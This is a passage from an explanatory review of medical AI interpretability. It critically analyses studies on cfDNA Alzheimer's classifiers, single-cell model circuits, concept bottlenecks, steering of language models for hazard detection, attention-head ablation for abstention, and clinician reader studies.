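| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, so the classifier probably separates patients from controls to some degree, but it could be anywhere from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, for example, there would be 156 patient-control pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the patient scored higher in about 122 of them. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.08.

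Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than methylation. The two intervals overlap between 0.56 and 0.79, so the results are compatible with the same true value, such as 0.70, but also with a real difference. Goodfire gives no interval for the difference, but we can estimate one from the widths of the published intervals. The difference is 0.23, and its interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.55 if the two classifiers' errors are independent. Both classifiers were scored on the same 25 people, so their errors may well be correlated, which would narrow the interval. With a correlation of 0.5, it would run from about 0 to 0.46. The evidence therefore leans towards fragment length but doesn't establish that it is better.

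The study is even less able to show that methylation is uninformative, because methylation's interval reaches 0.79, above the score for fragment length. Methylation might also carry a real signal that laboratory differences between the two cohorts distorted, in which case better sample handling could restore it.

The gain from combining measures (0.78 to 0.84) is far too small to detect with 25 people. Goodfire also scored six versions of the classifier on the same group, and the highest of six noisy scores is probably an overestimate. Reducing the width of the interval for fragment length from 0.39 to 0.10 would take roughly 15 times as many people, or about 380.

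Goodfire then tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, and it scored 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62). If the signal were a general effect of brain cells dying, or of being ill and under medical care, the classifier should have separated at least some of these patients from controls. Goodfire sees the result as a hint that the test could help tell the two diseases apart.

That may be right, but a classifier can also have an AUROC of 0.51 because the new samples were handled differently. Ruling this out would require the same dataset to include Alzheimer's patients whom the classifier does recognise. Also, an AUROC of 0.51 only shows that people with Parkinson's score about the same as the controls in their dataset, so both groups could have scored as high as people with Alzheimer's. Showing that the classifier can tell the two diseases apart would require comparing Parkinson's patients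 directly with Alzheimer's patients.

### How fragment length could mislead

Fragment length depends partly on how a blood sample is handled after it is drawn. If the sample sits too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA, which lowers the share of short ones. Suppose short fragments make up 20% of the DNA in samples processed quickly and 10% in samples processed slowly, and Alzheimer's does not affect these shares. Suppose also that the patients give blood in a hospital clinic next to a laboratory, while most of the controls give blood elsewhere.

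| | Processed quickly (20% short) | Processed slowly (10% short) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 people with Alzheimer's | 32 | 8 |
| 40 controls | 8 | 32 |

These groups make 1,600 patient-control pairs. The patient has a higher share of short fragments in 1,024 of them and the same share in 512. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.80, which is as good as Goodfire's result even though the measure has nothing to do with the disease. This is called confounding, and processing time is the confounder. If we compared only the samples processed quickly, the AUROC would fall to 0.5.

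Testing on a second cohort can expose the false signal if the second study handled blood samples differently. If that study processed every tube at the same speed, the false signal would disappear. But the error would remain if both cohorts shared the same difference between patients and controls. For example, if patients in the second study also gave blood at the clinic and controls elsewhere, the AUROC would stay at 0.80. A difference between the cohorts, such as a different sequencing machine, is less likely to produce this kind of error because it affects the new cohort's patients and controls alike. OPTIMA (Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing) is also an Oxford study, so some shared sample-handling practices are plausible.

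Goodfire guarded against the simplest version of the problem by ranking the 354 regions on each measure for each person and using the ranks instead of the original values. If three regions have average fragment lengths of 160, 165 and 170, their ranks are 1, 2 and 3. A delay that adds 5 to all of them leaves the ranks unchanged. But if something adds 8 to the first region only, its average becomes 168 and the ranks become 2, 1 and 3.

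Some confounders could have that uneven effect. The 354 regions come from both neural and immune cell types. If people with Alzheimer's have more infections, or take medicines that change which immune cells die, the immune regions would shift but the neural ones would not. This difference would survive the ranking and appear in every cohort where patients have the same infections and take the same medicines. The signal would be biological, but it would not be a sign of Alzheimer's itself. The Parkinson's result is some evidence against these explanations, but people with Parkinson's take different medicines.

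Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may track real pathology or may correlate with confounders. It found that some of the informative regions lie within 10,000 base pairs of genes already linked to Alzheimer's risk. This is encouraging, but in a long list of regions some will lie near such genes by chance, and the study does not show that these regions control the genes.

Several experiments could separate the explanations. A laboratory could split one person's blood into several tubes and process them after different delays. If the classifier's score changed, it would depend on handling as well as biology. The laboratory could also process samples from patients and controls together, in random order, without knowing which was which. Researchers could compare people with and without Alzheimer's who take the same medicines, or follow people over several years to see whether their DNA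 fragments change before their memory does. To establish a mechanism, they would need to show in living cells that the disease process alters how DNA breaks.

### From the blood test to the clinic

Not all of these findings have gone through the same checks. Prima Mente described Pleiades in a 2025 preprint, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, which reports high accuracy for both Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. A later paper, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, was accepted by ICML, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. Its abstract covers tasks such as predicting which stretches of DNA regulate genes, and does not mention Alzheimer's. Peer review of that paper supports the model's ability to interpret DNA, but not the use of fragment length as a marker of disease.

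Goodfire published the fragment-length study on its own website. It says validation in larger cohorts is under way, and on its company page it promises a separate publication after experimental validation. According to the same page, Prima Mente is working towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

A clinical study of Pleiades, called SANDBOX, is running at 15 sites in the United Kingdom, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet. It aims to help sort patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease and manage National Health Service waiting lists. The study concerns the full model, so even a good result wouldn't show that the 11 measures work or that fragment length explains the model's success.

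GEN also reports that Pleiades had an 89% success rate in detecting early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97% in combination with protein markers such as pTau-217. The article does not define "success rate", so we can't compare these figures with the AUROCs above. pTau-217 is a strong marker for Alzheimer's by itself, so without the score for the proteins alone, we can't tell how much Pleiades contributed to the 97%. GEN also makes a stronger claim about the biology than Goodfire does, writing that Pleiades "demonstrated" that fragmentation patterns can act as biomarkers, while Goodfire calls its own work an early proof of concept.

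### Genes that rise and fall together

Oliver Whang, in a New York Times Magazine article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), writes that researchers need to treat AI more like a natural phenomenon than a human invention. On this view, researchers working with a biological model have two natural phenomena to study, the network and the cell, and a discovery about one may not hold for the other.

A network can predict a gene's activity from another gene that has no effect on it. For example, suppose gene C switches on both gene A and gene B, while A has no effect on B. A network trained on thousands of ordinary cells to predict B learns to copy the value of A, because A and B are always on or off together.

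| Cell | Gene C | Gene A | Gene B in the cell | Network's prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cell, C on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary cell, C off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C on, A silenced in the laboratory | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher removes A's activation from the network, the prediction for B falls from 1 to 0. "A causes B" is therefore true of the network, even though it is false of the cell. Revealing the mistake would take an experiment on real cells rather than further work on the network, because the network was trained on ordinary cells, which provide no evidence about what happens when someone silences A.

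Such experiments exist for two well-known models, Geneformer and scGPT, which each learned from measurements of gene activity in roughly 30 million single cells. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed sparse autoencoder features at one layer and measured how features in later layers changed. Repeating this in four setups produced 96,892 connections.

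Many of the connections appear to match known biology. In Geneformer, for example, removing a feature for DNA damage weakened later features for cell division. The two are also linked in real cells, because a cell with damaged DNA stops dividing until it has repaired the damage. About 53% of the labelled connections in the main Geneformer setup joined features that shared at least one biological label.

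This resemblance is less impressive than it looks, because the share depends heavily on the autoencoder's dictionary of features. When Kendiukhov kept the same cells but switched to an autoencoder trained on more varied tissue, the share rose to 68.8%. Changing the cells while keeping that autoencoder left it almost unchanged, at 68.5%.

Kendiukhov then turned the connections into predictions about genes. If removing a feature lowers a later one, silencing a gene in the first feature should reduce the activity of genes in the second. Kendiukhov could check these predictions against an experiment in which researchers had silenced 2,023 genes, one at a time, in a leukaemia cell line. The circuits included 599 of these genes, which allowed 282,250 comparisons.

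The predicted direction was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Predicted and measured effect sizes had a rank correlation of 0.038, which is close to zero. For 36 of the 599 genes, the predicted targets responded significantly more often than other genes at the 5% level, but about 30 would do so by chance. Restricting the predictions to connections found in both models raised directional accuracy only to 57.3%.

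Even the 56.4% may overstate the result, because accuracy by chance isn't necessarily 50%. In 65% to 89% of the connections, depending on the setup, removing the earlier feature lowered the later one. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the predictions were for a decrease and 60% of the measured changes were decreases. Predictions made without knowing which genes affect which would then be right in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of cases. Shuffling the predictions among the genes would show how much of the result the imbalance toward decreases could explain.

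Some of the failure in this test could come from translating features into genes, rather than from what the models learned. A feature stands for a group of genes, and Kendiukhov used the top ten from each, so one connection between two features can produce a hundred predictions about pairs of genes. Removing a whole feature is also a much broader change than silencing one of its genes.

A companion study, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), avoids part of the problem by giving Geneformer measurements from cells in which a gene had actually been silenced. The study covers 48 transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If the model had learned how these proteins control their targets, silencing one should mainly change the features that contain its known targets.

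Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes in the experiment. But the response matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6%), far short of the study's goal of 30%. An autoencoder trained on more varied tissue raised the number to 5, but none of the original 3 was among them, which suggests that chance played a large part. The database of known targets is incomplete, so some correct responses may have counted as failures, but it would have to be missing a great deal to account for 43 failures out of 48.

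The same study found that the features do affect Geneformer's predictions. Kendiukhov zeroed 50 of them, one at a time, and the median effect on predictions for the feature's own genes was 2.36 times the effect on predictions for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, but that test used placeholder values instead of real gene activity. An explanation of Geneformer based on these features can therefore be correct, even though silencing the same genes in a cell would often have a different effect. Kendiukhov concludes that both models mostly learned which genes are active together, and suggests training future models on cells whose genes researchers have altered.

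How much this matters depends on what the signal is for. A diagnostic test doesn't need to measure a cause of the disease. Short DNA fragments could be useful for diagnosis even if nobody understood why they accompany Alzheimer's, as long as they do so reliably in new patients, including those with other illnesses and medicines. Prima Mente also hopes its model will help identify drug targets, which requires more than a reliable association. A drug that changed the fragments would help patients only if the fragments, or whatever the drug altered to change them, contributed to the disease.

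## Using an explanation to correct a wrong prediction

Suppose a hospital has established that its classifier misses untreated collapsed lungs because it relies on the chest drain. The hospital can act on this explanation in three ways. If the software displays intermediate findings, such as "lung edge displaced", a doctor can correct a wrong one and the software will recompute its answer. Engineers can steer the network by adding to its activations while it runs, or they can remove the feature that represents the drain.

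Fixing the drain unit at zero has a side effect even in the toy classifier. The classifier now ranks the patients correctly, but none of them scores above the threshold of 0. It flags nobody, including the treated patient it used to flag correctly, until someone lowers the threshold. To judge a correction, we therefore need to know how many errors it fixes, how many correct answers it breaks and how many false alarms it adds.

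### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts only from findings that people can read. One part of the network, $g$, gives the image $x$ a score for each named concept. A second part, $f$, receives only those scores, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied this design to knee X-rays, using a collection of 36,369 data points. Their model scored ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and used them to grade the severity of osteoarthritis from 0 to 3. One version trains both parts together by minimising

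$$L = L_{\text{grade}}\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept}}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

$y$ is the radiologist's grade and $c_j$ is the radiologist's label for concept $j$. A large $\lambda$ keeps the concept scores close to the labels, while a small $\lambda$ lets the scores encode almost any information that helps the network predict the grade.

The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on this task. Its root-mean-square error was 0.42 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues then simulated a doctor's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the radiologists' labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a model trained with $\lambda = 0.01$, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the model's concept scores no longer matched the concepts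 they were named after.

These corrections always agreed with the recorded labels, whereas a real doctor would sometimes change a concept that was already right. Knee osteoarthritis is also a favourable case because, unlike many diseases, it has a checklist of findings that radiologists use to assign the grade. The concepts are those same findings, so correcting them supplies much of the answer.

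A bottleneck can also reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. Koh and colleagues trained models on bird photographs in which each species had its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds and the bottleneck model 48%. The concepts helped because many species share a wing colour, so each colour appeared against several backgrounds during training. A bottleneck would do less to stop a model relying on chest drains if nearly every X-ray labelled "lung edge displaced" also showed a drain.

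### How information leaks past the concepts

A concept score is usually a number such as 0.3 rather than a yes or no, and its exact value can carry information unrelated to the concept. For example, among 100 patients whose X-rays show no displaced lung edge, 50 might have a small collapse and a drain, while the other 50 are healthy. Suppose the network gives a lung-edge score of 0.3 when there is a drain and 0.1 when there isn't. Both scores mean "probably not displaced", but the final part of the model can learn to flag every patient who scores above 0.2.

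A doctor would see only a lung-edge score, although the prediction depends entirely on the drain. If the doctor correctly changed that score from 0.3 to 0, the model would stop flagging a patient who does have a collapsed lung.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

$$I_{\text{leakage}} = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

where $c$ stands for the concepts as yes-or-no values, $\hat{c}$ for the graded scores, $y$ for the label and $H$ for the remaining uncertainty. For the 100 patients, the yes-or-no value leaves an even chance of a collapse, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The graded score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit.

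Training the two parts separately doesn't prevent this. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage even when the concept predictor had never been trained on the final task, and even when the concepts were irrelevant to it. In one example, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only scores for "4" and "5". Yes-or-no scores can't separate a 7 from an 8, since neither digit is a 4 or a 5, but graded scores can still differ between them.

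Information can also leak from one concept into another. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) points out that this may help the model correct its own errors. But it can also interfere with a doctor's corrections. A doctor might set "lung edge displaced" to 0 while the score for another finding still reflects the evidence for displacement.

Converting every score to yes or no before the final step stops the leak if the concept predictor is trained separately, but it makes the model less accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. Some developers therefore add a direct route from the image to the answer, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that performance can fall substantially without one. But Koh and colleagues warn that nobody can then cleanly edit a single concept, because the direct route may carry the same finding.

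### A test on missed medical hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether access to a language model's internals helps correct its mistakes. The test used 400 short patient cases, and three physicians had judged whether each contained a hazard that required action. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of these contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 12 of these contained a hazard.

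The models answered in free text. A program counted an answer as detecting a hazard if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised false alarms in 40 of the 256 harmless cases. Steerling-8B, which has a built-in layer of 33,732 named concepts, detected 51 hazards (35%) and raised 78 false alarms.

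A probe trained on Qwen's activations at layer 23 separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's 45% from this and report a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points.

They then tried to close the gap. In Steerling, they changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder at layer 14 and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average values in the detected cases. They also steered Qwen by adding a direction to its activations:

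$$h' = h + \alpha\, d \qquad\qquad d = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{detected}} - \bar{h}_{\text{missed}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{detected}} - \bar{h}_{\text{missed}} \rVert}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation vector for hazards that Qwen had detected or missed, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. The paper counts this same calculation as two methods, activation patching at layer 22 and truthfulness steering at layer 23, so the study compares three kinds of correction rather than four.

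| Edit | Model | Misses fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set hazard concepts to zero | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Set random concepts to zero (control) | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Set 20 autoencoder features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Add direction at layer 22, strength 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Add direction at layer 23, strength 10 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
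| Add random direction, strength 5 (control) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written cases. Even the best edit left 60 of Qwen's 79 misses uncorrected. Basu and colleagues conclude that the gap persists across all their methods, and suggest that steering a model while it runs may have fundamental limits.

### How large the gap really is

The 53-point figure compares two different measures, since sensitivity depends on a threshold and AUROC doesn't. The toy classifier in the first section had an AUROC of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 80%, both calculated from the same scores, so a gap between the two measures doesn't by itself show that a model contains information missing from its output. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly and Qwen 70%.

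The keyword list also understated Qwen's sensitivity. It included "call your doctor" but not phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, so at least 40 of its 79 "misses" had been acceptable answers that the first list didn't recognize. Basu and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the effects of steering, because they scored the steered answers the same way. But if steering only changed the phrasing of an acceptable answer, that answer could still be counted as fixed. This may explain some of the 19 "fixes", especially since the steering direction came from cases sorted with the same list.

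The probe's task was also easier than it seems, because physicians wrote 92% of the hazard cases, while 73% of the harmless cases were real messages. A rule that called every physician-written case a hazard would be right 80% of the time, which is better than Qwen. The probe may have partly learned to distinguish the physicians' writing style from that of real messages. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, so a simple classifier that counted words might do nearly as well. Training and testing the probe on only the physician-written cases would better show how much Qwen represents about hazards.

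### Why the edits did so little

Before any editing, Steerling flagged 33% of the hazards and 33% of the harmless cases in the real messages, which is no better than flagging at random. Editing its hazard concepts might fail simply because the model had little useful information about hazards.

Chance may also explain most of the changes in Steerling's answers. Basu and colleagues sampled the baseline answers randomly from the model's word probabilities. They mention turning off random sampling when they added directions to Qwen, but not for Steerling. If Steerling's answers were redrawn with the original 36% chance of containing a listed phrase, we would expect about 30 of the 85 misses to be "fixed" and 30 of the 47 correct detections to be "broken". The random edits fixed 26 misses and broke 29 correct detections. A fixed random seed doesn't prevent this, because a tiny change in the probabilities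 can alter one word and then everything after it.

This would also resolve an apparent inconsistency in the paper. The paper attributes the failure to the concepts barely affecting the output, since 99.92% of their activations were below 0.01, but editing the concepts overturned more than half of the correct detections.

The autoencoder result is weak evidence about autoencoders in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on 62,662 activation vectors, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. Ghosh and colleagues found that even 5 million vectors were too few for most features to settle. About 1,455 features were active for each token, which is hardly sparse, so changing 20 of them may have been a very small edit. The researchers chose those 20 for their association with hazards, and no one had shown that they caused the answers.

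It is suspicious that the edit had no effect at all, because replacing a layer's activations with an imperfect reconstruction usually changes a few answers, and even a weak push in a random direction at layer 23 changed 14 of the 144 results. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. An edit that was too small, or that never reached the model because of a software error, would explain the lack of effect at least as well. Measuring how far the edit moved the activations and the next-word probabilities would show which explanation is right.

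Adding a direction is the only method here with evidence of a specific effect. At strength 5, the layer-23 direction fixed 10 more cases than it broke, while a random direction broke 6 more than it fixed. The researchers did not test a random direction at strength 10, the setting with the best result. They also tested the layer-23 direction on the same 144 cases they had used to calculate it, which probably overstates its effect.

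More importantly, the paper doesn't report how steering affected the 256 harmless cases. The steering direction points from missed hazards towards detected ones, so it might just make Qwen recommend urgent care more often. A program that told every patient to call a doctor would correct all 79 misses and keep all 65 detections, but it would also raise a false alarm in every harmless case.

Two narrower findings still hold despite these objections. Choosing Steerling's concepts for their link to hazards worked no better than choosing them at random, and pushing Qwen's activations along one direction at one layer left most of the counted misses unfixed. The evidence doesn't support the broader claims of near-perfect internal knowledge and a fundamental limit on steering. In *PSF-Med*, editing an autoencoder feature changed MedGemma's answers, so edits of this kind can work in at least some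 medical models.

Basu and colleagues also propose using the probe without steering, by running it alongside the model and sending suspicious cases to a person. This seems more promising than their attempts at correction, but it would still need testing on messages from a single source, so that the probe couldn't rely on who wrote them.

### Getting a model to admit that it can't see

An edit can be useful without producing the right diagnosis. If part of an image is unreadable, the safest answer is often "unknown". *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for attention heads that push medical vision-language models to answer anyway.

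They started with image questions that a model had answered correctly, then blacked out the part of each image that mattered for the answer. The prompt explicitly allowed the answer "unknown". Using 70% of the examples, they removed heads one at a time and selected the ones whose removal made "unknown" much more likely on the blacked-out images but did little harm on the original images. They tested the selected heads on the remaining 30%.

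In Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model with 1,152 heads, removing six of them raised the share of "unknown" answers on blacked-out images from 37.9% to 65.2%. Removing six random heads raised it to 45.5%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 132 images, with 50 "unknown" answers before the six heads were removed and 86 after. In another model, InternVL3.5 4B, the share rose from 22.6% to 32.3%, which could be as few as three more images out of 31.

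The edit also lowered accuracy on clear images, by 9.3 percentage points in Hulu-Med 4B, 11.1 in InternVL3.5 4B and 6.8 in Qwen3-VL-8B. Whether the edit is worthwhile depends on how common unreadable images are. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 images hide the finding and Hulu-Med would answer all the others correctly without the edit. The edit would add about 14 appropriate abstentions and lose about 89 correct answers. The gains would equal the losses only if about a quarter of the images were unreadable. Losing a correct answer does less harm if the model says "unknown" instead, because a doctor would then read the image, but the accuracy figures don't separate abstentions from wrong answers.

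The paper is inconsistent about this loss of accuracy. The main text says that removing the heads restores uncertainty "without degrading correct answers". When random heads are removed instead, accuracy on clear images is 88.4% in one table and 96.9% in another, apparently for the same test. If the higher figure is right, removing the chosen heads lowered accuracy about three times as much as removing random ones.

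Zhu and colleagues also added visual noise to the relevant region instead of covering it. With the lightest noise, abstentions rose from 1.8% to 35.5%. The team counts this as a success, but the finding may still have been readable under light noise, in which case many of the new abstentions would be unnecessary.

The chosen heads may not suit other data either. Heads selected on a different medical collection raised abstentions on the original collection by 4.6 points, while heads selected on the original raised them by 27.3. A hospital would probably have to repeat the search on its own images.

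### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who wants a model to abstain more often could also prompt it to do so, or train it further on examples of the desired behaviour (fine-tuning). Steering is worth using only if it works better than these simpler methods or improves results when combined with them.

Zhu and colleagues made this comparison for Hulu-Med 4B on two problems: the blacked-out images and misleading text, where a sentence before the question contradicted the image. For each problem they removed a separate set of six heads. The fine-tuned model learned from examples with the correct response, and preference tuning also showed the model which of two responses was better.

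| Change to Hulu-Med 4B | Follows misleading text | Accuracy without misleading text | Says "unknown" on blacked-out images | Accuracy on clear images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 100% | 37.9% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 22.3% | 97.2% | 54.6% | 97.0% |
| Preference tuning | 19.5% | 97.4% | 57.6% | 96.2% |
| Remove chosen heads | 14.4% | 96.4% | 65.2% | 90.7% |
| Fine-tuning and head removal | 10.8% | 96.9% | 69.7% | 92.4% |

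The original accuracies are 100% only because the test used questions that the model had already answered correctly.

Removing heads worked best of the single changes against misleading text, though it lowered accuracy by about one point more than either kind of training. This is the paper's strongest result, but it depends on where the text appears. When the false sentence came immediately before the answer, the model still followed it 70% of the time after the heads were removed, down from 98%.

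Head removal compares less favourably on blacked-out images, where it produced more abstentions than preference tuning but lost more than twice as much accuracy. A fine-tuned model might abstain more often if it were trained on more examples of "unknown", so a fair test would compare the methods at the same accuracy.

Removing a few heads chosen for this failure worked much better than an older method that Zhu and colleagues tested, which pushes activations along a general "truthfulness" direction. With the older method, the model still followed the misleading text 34.1% of the time, and its accuracy without that text fell to 91.0%.

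Prompting has had mixed results. In *PSF-Med*, rewriting each question in a standard form achieved most of the benefit of clamping a feature, with less loss of accuracy. In the test with blacked-out images, the prompt already allowed the model to say "unknown", but Hulu-Med still answered most of the questions. Prompting is at least easy to try first, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

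In both studies, combining the internal edit with the simpler method worked better than either alone, so steering may be more useful as an addition to prompting and fine-tuning than as a replacement.

### Removing scanner differences from pathology images

Some corrections target features that should never affect the prediction, such as the make of the scanner. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such features from a model that predicts whether prostate cancer will return within five years of surgery.

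The foundation model H0-mini turns each patch of a tissue image into 768 activations, and the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to split these into 3,840 features. To find the features that depend on the scanner, they used 8,141 tissue samples, each imaged on two scanners. Since the tissue was the same, any consistent difference between the paired images had to come from the scanning. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two scanners apart and used its weights to rank the features. They then set the top-ranked features to zero and trained a new relapse classifier on the rest, using images from only one scanner.

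They then tested it on both scanners and on four variants that neither the autoencoder nor the classifiers had seen, such as thinner or thicker tissue slices.

| AUROC for relapse | H0-mini activations | All 3,840 features | 256 features removed | 3,500 features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two original scanners | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| Four unseen variants | 0.614 | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.622 |

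Removing 3,500 features raised the average AUROC on the unseen variants by less than 0.01 compared with H0-mini's own activations. That is a small part of the 0.07 difference between the original scanners and those variants. The AUROC rose on three of the variants but fell from 0.605 to 0.586 on the thin slices.

It is also unclear whether the improvement came from removing scanner information. Discarding 91% of the features leaves a much simpler classifier, and simpler classifiers are often more accurate on unfamiliar data. Witte and colleagues compared removing scanner features with removing random ones, using a measure of how the images cluster. Removing scanner features reduced the scanner's influence, while removing up to about 1,000 random features had little effect. The same comparison for relapse prediction would show whether it matters which features are removed. Korznikov and colleagues'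 experiments with partly random autoencoders are a good reason to require that comparison.

A hospital would also have to decide how many features to remove. The best number was 256 for the original scanners and 3,500 for the unseen variants, so choosing it would probably require local images from patients with known outcomes. All six variants came from one internal collection, so the study tested changes in scanning and tissue preparation but not a move to another hospital, where the patients and their treatment would also differ.

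## Testing whether explanations help clinicians

A doctor who learns that the software flagged a collapsed lung because of the chest drain can check the lung edge and overrule the software, without anyone editing the network. But the doctor might instead find the explanation reassuring and accept the mistake. Researchers test which happens in a reader study, where clinicians judge archived cases with and without help.

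### Building a reader study

Clinicians should judge cases in three conditions: alone, with the software's prediction, and with the prediction plus an explanation. A study without the prediction-only condition can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

Researchers can assign each clinician to one condition at random, or have every clinician work in all of them. The second design needs fewer clinicians, but they must have time between sessions to forget the cases. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers saw the same brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, without knowing how the study worked. To build trust, the researchers showed them five cases before the first session in which the software had been right. Hospitals may well introduce new software this way, but seeing these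 cases could also make readers more willing to accept a false alarm.

To detect over-reliance (following wrong advice), a study has to include some wrong predictions without telling the clinicians which they are. It should also measure under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). It therefore has to report clinicians' accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions, along with how often they changed their answers, how confident they were and how long they took.

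A sham explanation, such as a heat map from a network with scrambled weights, is also a useful control. If readers do just as well with the sham, the content of the real explanation didn't matter.

### When an explanation raises trust in everything

Suppose a doctor reads 100 X-rays and decides whether each shows a collapsed lung. The software is right about 80 and wrong about 20. Working alone, the doctor is right about 64 of those 80 and 12 of those 20.

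The doctor and the software therefore disagree on 28 X-rays. The software is right on 16 of them and wrong on 12. When shown only the prediction, the doctor switches to the software's answer in half of the disagreements. An explanation that looks convincing whether or not the software is right raises this to three-quarters.

| The doctor sees | Correct when software is right (of 80) | Correct when software is wrong (of 20) | Total correct |
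|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Prediction | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Prediction and convincing explanation | 76 | 3 | 79 |
| Prediction and useful explanation | 76 | 9 | 85 |

The convincing explanation raises total accuracy by one case, but only because the software is usually right. Telling the doctor to trust the software more would have had the same effect. With this explanation, the doctor catches 3 of the software's 20 errors, and if the software were wrong more than a quarter of the time, the explanation would lower total accuracy. Only the explanation in the bottom row makes the doctor better at telling good advice from bad. With it, the doctor adopts the software's answer in three-quarters of the disagreements when the software is right, but in only a quarter when it is wrong.

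### Earlier trials

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice that a model is biased. In the study, 457 US clinicians saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the predictions they were shown came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed heart failure in anyone with a high body mass index. The heat maps for these predictions marked irrelevant parts of the image, which should have been a warning.

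The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without help. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, and biased predictions with heat maps lowered it by 9.1. The difference of about 2 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit from the heat maps, but most of the drop in accuracy remained when clinicians saw them.

Results for melanoma, a skin cancer, are more encouraging. A 2024 trial by Chanda and colleagues found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust, but not their accuracy, compared with the prediction alone. The group's later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues), found that accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points. Its explanations used the visual signs that dermatologists look for themselves, so they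 may be easier to check than a heat map.

### The same explanations for the public and for doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with photographs of skin. In the first, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone saw an AI model's prediction and confidence for each image, and the model was wrong about two of the 12. Some groups also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V.

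The table shows how people's accuracy changed after they saw the advice, in percentage points. The last column, calculated from these changes, gives the error rate at which the advice would stop helping if people's reactions stayed the same.

| Advice | Software right | Software wrong | Overall | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 37% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 38% |
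| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 39% |
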